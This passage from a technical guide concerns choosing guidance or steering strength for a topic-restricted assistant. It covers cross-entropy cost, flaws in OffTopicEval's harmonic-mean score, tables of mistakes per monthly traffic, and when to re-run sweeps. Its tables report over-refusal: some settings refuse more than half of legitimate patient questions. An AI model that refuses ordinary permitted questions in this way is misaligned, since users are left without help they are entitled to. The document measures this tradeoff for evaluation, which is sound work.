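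They prove, for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, that the added cross-entropy grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small. If a strength of 1 added 0.01, a strength of 2 would add about 0.04 and a strength of 3 about 0.09. This is because a perfectly trained model is already at the bottom of the curve, where a small step in either direction adds very little cross-entropy. In their experiments on eleven real models, the curve had the same shape near zero strength.

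At very high strengths the curve flattens out again, because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Someone who tested only high strengths would see a level line and might wrongly conclude that extra strength doesn't reduce quality.

The theory implies that any steering makes prediction slightly worse on average. A model can predict ordinary text slightly less well and still solve more problems, so this is consistent with the arithmetic results in which a little guidance raised accuracy. But a cross-entropy budget might rule out a setting that improves the answers the developer cares about. The same calculation should hold for a single guided token, because guidance also adds a multiple of a fixed difference to the logits, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested only activation steering.

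### Combining everything into one score

A single combined score seems to remove the need for a choice. An early example is "perplexity-normalized effect size", from von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, which combines how well steering produced a concept with how much fluency the model lost. OffTopicEval uses a harmonic mean. If A is acceptance and R is the average of the two refusal rates:

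combined score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so an assistant that refuses everything, or nothing, gets a score of zero. An ordinary average would give it 50. But the formula can still give very different assistants almost the same score, as it does for three of Llama's settings:

| Setting | In-domain questions accepted (%) | Average of the two refusal rates (%) | Combined score |
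|---|---|---|---|
| Negative baseline, γ = 4 | 96.15 | 33.84 | 50.06 |
| Default baseline, γ = 2 | 72.54 | 38.00 | 49.87 |
| Default baseline, γ = 3 | 43.89 | 55.53 | 49.03 |

The scores are within about one point of each other, but the first assistant refuses about one legitimate question in 26, the second more than one in four, and the third more than half.

The formula weighs the two mistakes against each other in a ratio that few people would choose on purpose. If the first setting refused, on average, one more off-topic question per hundred, its acceptance of legitimate questions could fall from 96% to 89% without lowering its combined score.

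Comparisons between models have the same problem. In Lei and colleagues' English results, Mistral 24B has a higher combined score than Qwen3 235B (79.96 against 77.77), but Mistral refused 27% of in-domain questions and Qwen only 1%. Readers may also want to recalculate a combined score before relying on it. Phi-4's separate results in Chinese give 70.7 under the formula, but the table lists 50.11.

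### Counting mistakes in expected use

A developer who knows roughly what users ask can replace the hidden exchange rate with an explicit one. Suppose an appointment assistant receives 10,000 questions a month, of which 9,500 are in-domain and 500 are direct off-topic questions. If it performed like Llama on the test, it would make these mistakes:

| Setting | Legitimate questions refused | Off-topic questions answered | Total mistakes |
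|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, γ = 1 | 105 | 410 | 515 |
| Negative baseline, γ = 2 | 174 | 280 | 454 |
| Negative baseline, γ = 3 | 277 | 224 | 501 |
| Negative baseline, γ = 4 | 366 | 186 | 552 |
| Default baseline, γ = 2 | 2,609 | 197 | 2,806 |
| Default baseline, γ = 3 | 5,330 | 96 | 5,426 |

If answering an off-topic question is as bad as refusing a patient, the negative baseline at γ = 2 is the best choice. If it is about twice as bad, the negative baseline is best at γ = 3, and from about 2.3 times as bad, at γ = 4. The default baseline at γ = 3 becomes the best choice only if one off-topic answer does as much harm as refusing 56 patients. Most developers could say whether their own ratio is nearer 2 or 56, even though few could give it exactly.

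The rules lead to four different choices from the same six settings:

| Rule | Chosen setting |
|---|---|
| Most direct refusals, with at least 95% acceptance | Negative baseline, γ = 4 |
| Most direct refusals, with at least 97% acceptance | Negative baseline, γ = 3 |
| Highest average refusal rate, with at least 70% acceptance | Default baseline, γ = 2 |
| Highest combined score | Negative baseline, γ = 4 |
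| Fewest mistakes in the invented month | Negative baseline, γ = 2 |

Because the rule matters this much, the developer should write it down before looking at the results. Otherwise, the developer can easily find a rule that justifies a favourite setting.

### When to run the sweep again

A chosen setting applies only to the model, prompt and questions that the tester used. Xenos and colleagues measured strength as a share of the size of the model's internal activations, so that a given number would mean the same thing in every model. The best strength still varied widely. For one concept, it was 0.5 on Llama, 0.2 on Qwen and 1.0 on Gemma. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each figure rests on ten prompts, but the results don't support copying a setting from one model to another.

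The same model can give different results in different set-ups. Under ordinary decoding, Llama 3.1 8B refused 25.47% of direct off-topic questions in Lei and colleagues' English test and 17.93% in Dong and colleagues' smaller version. The gap is about six times the standard error of the smaller test, so it probably comes from a difference in how the two groups ran the test. For the same reason, settings from two studies shouldn't go on the same plot.

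The tester needs to run a new sweep whenever the model version, system prompt, baseline prompt or plausibility threshold changes, because each of these affects what a given γ does. If only the judge changes, the tester can rescore the old answers.

If the users change, the developer may not need to collect new answers from the model. For example, if off-topic questions rose from 5% to 20% of the appointment assistant's traffic, the developer could recalculate the table of mistakes using the percentages already measured. If all kinds of mistakes counted equally, the best choice would move from γ = 2 to γ = 4 with the negative baseline. New kinds of questions require new tests, for example if patients start asking about insurance and the test set has no questions about it.

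A company can change a model it hosts without notice, so developers who use a hosted model should check their chosen setting regularly. Testing ordinary strength, the chosen setting and the next setting on either side on a few hundred saved questions is enough to spot a large change. A full sweep is needed if the chosen setting has dropped below the quality floor or a neighbouring setting now clearly dominates it.
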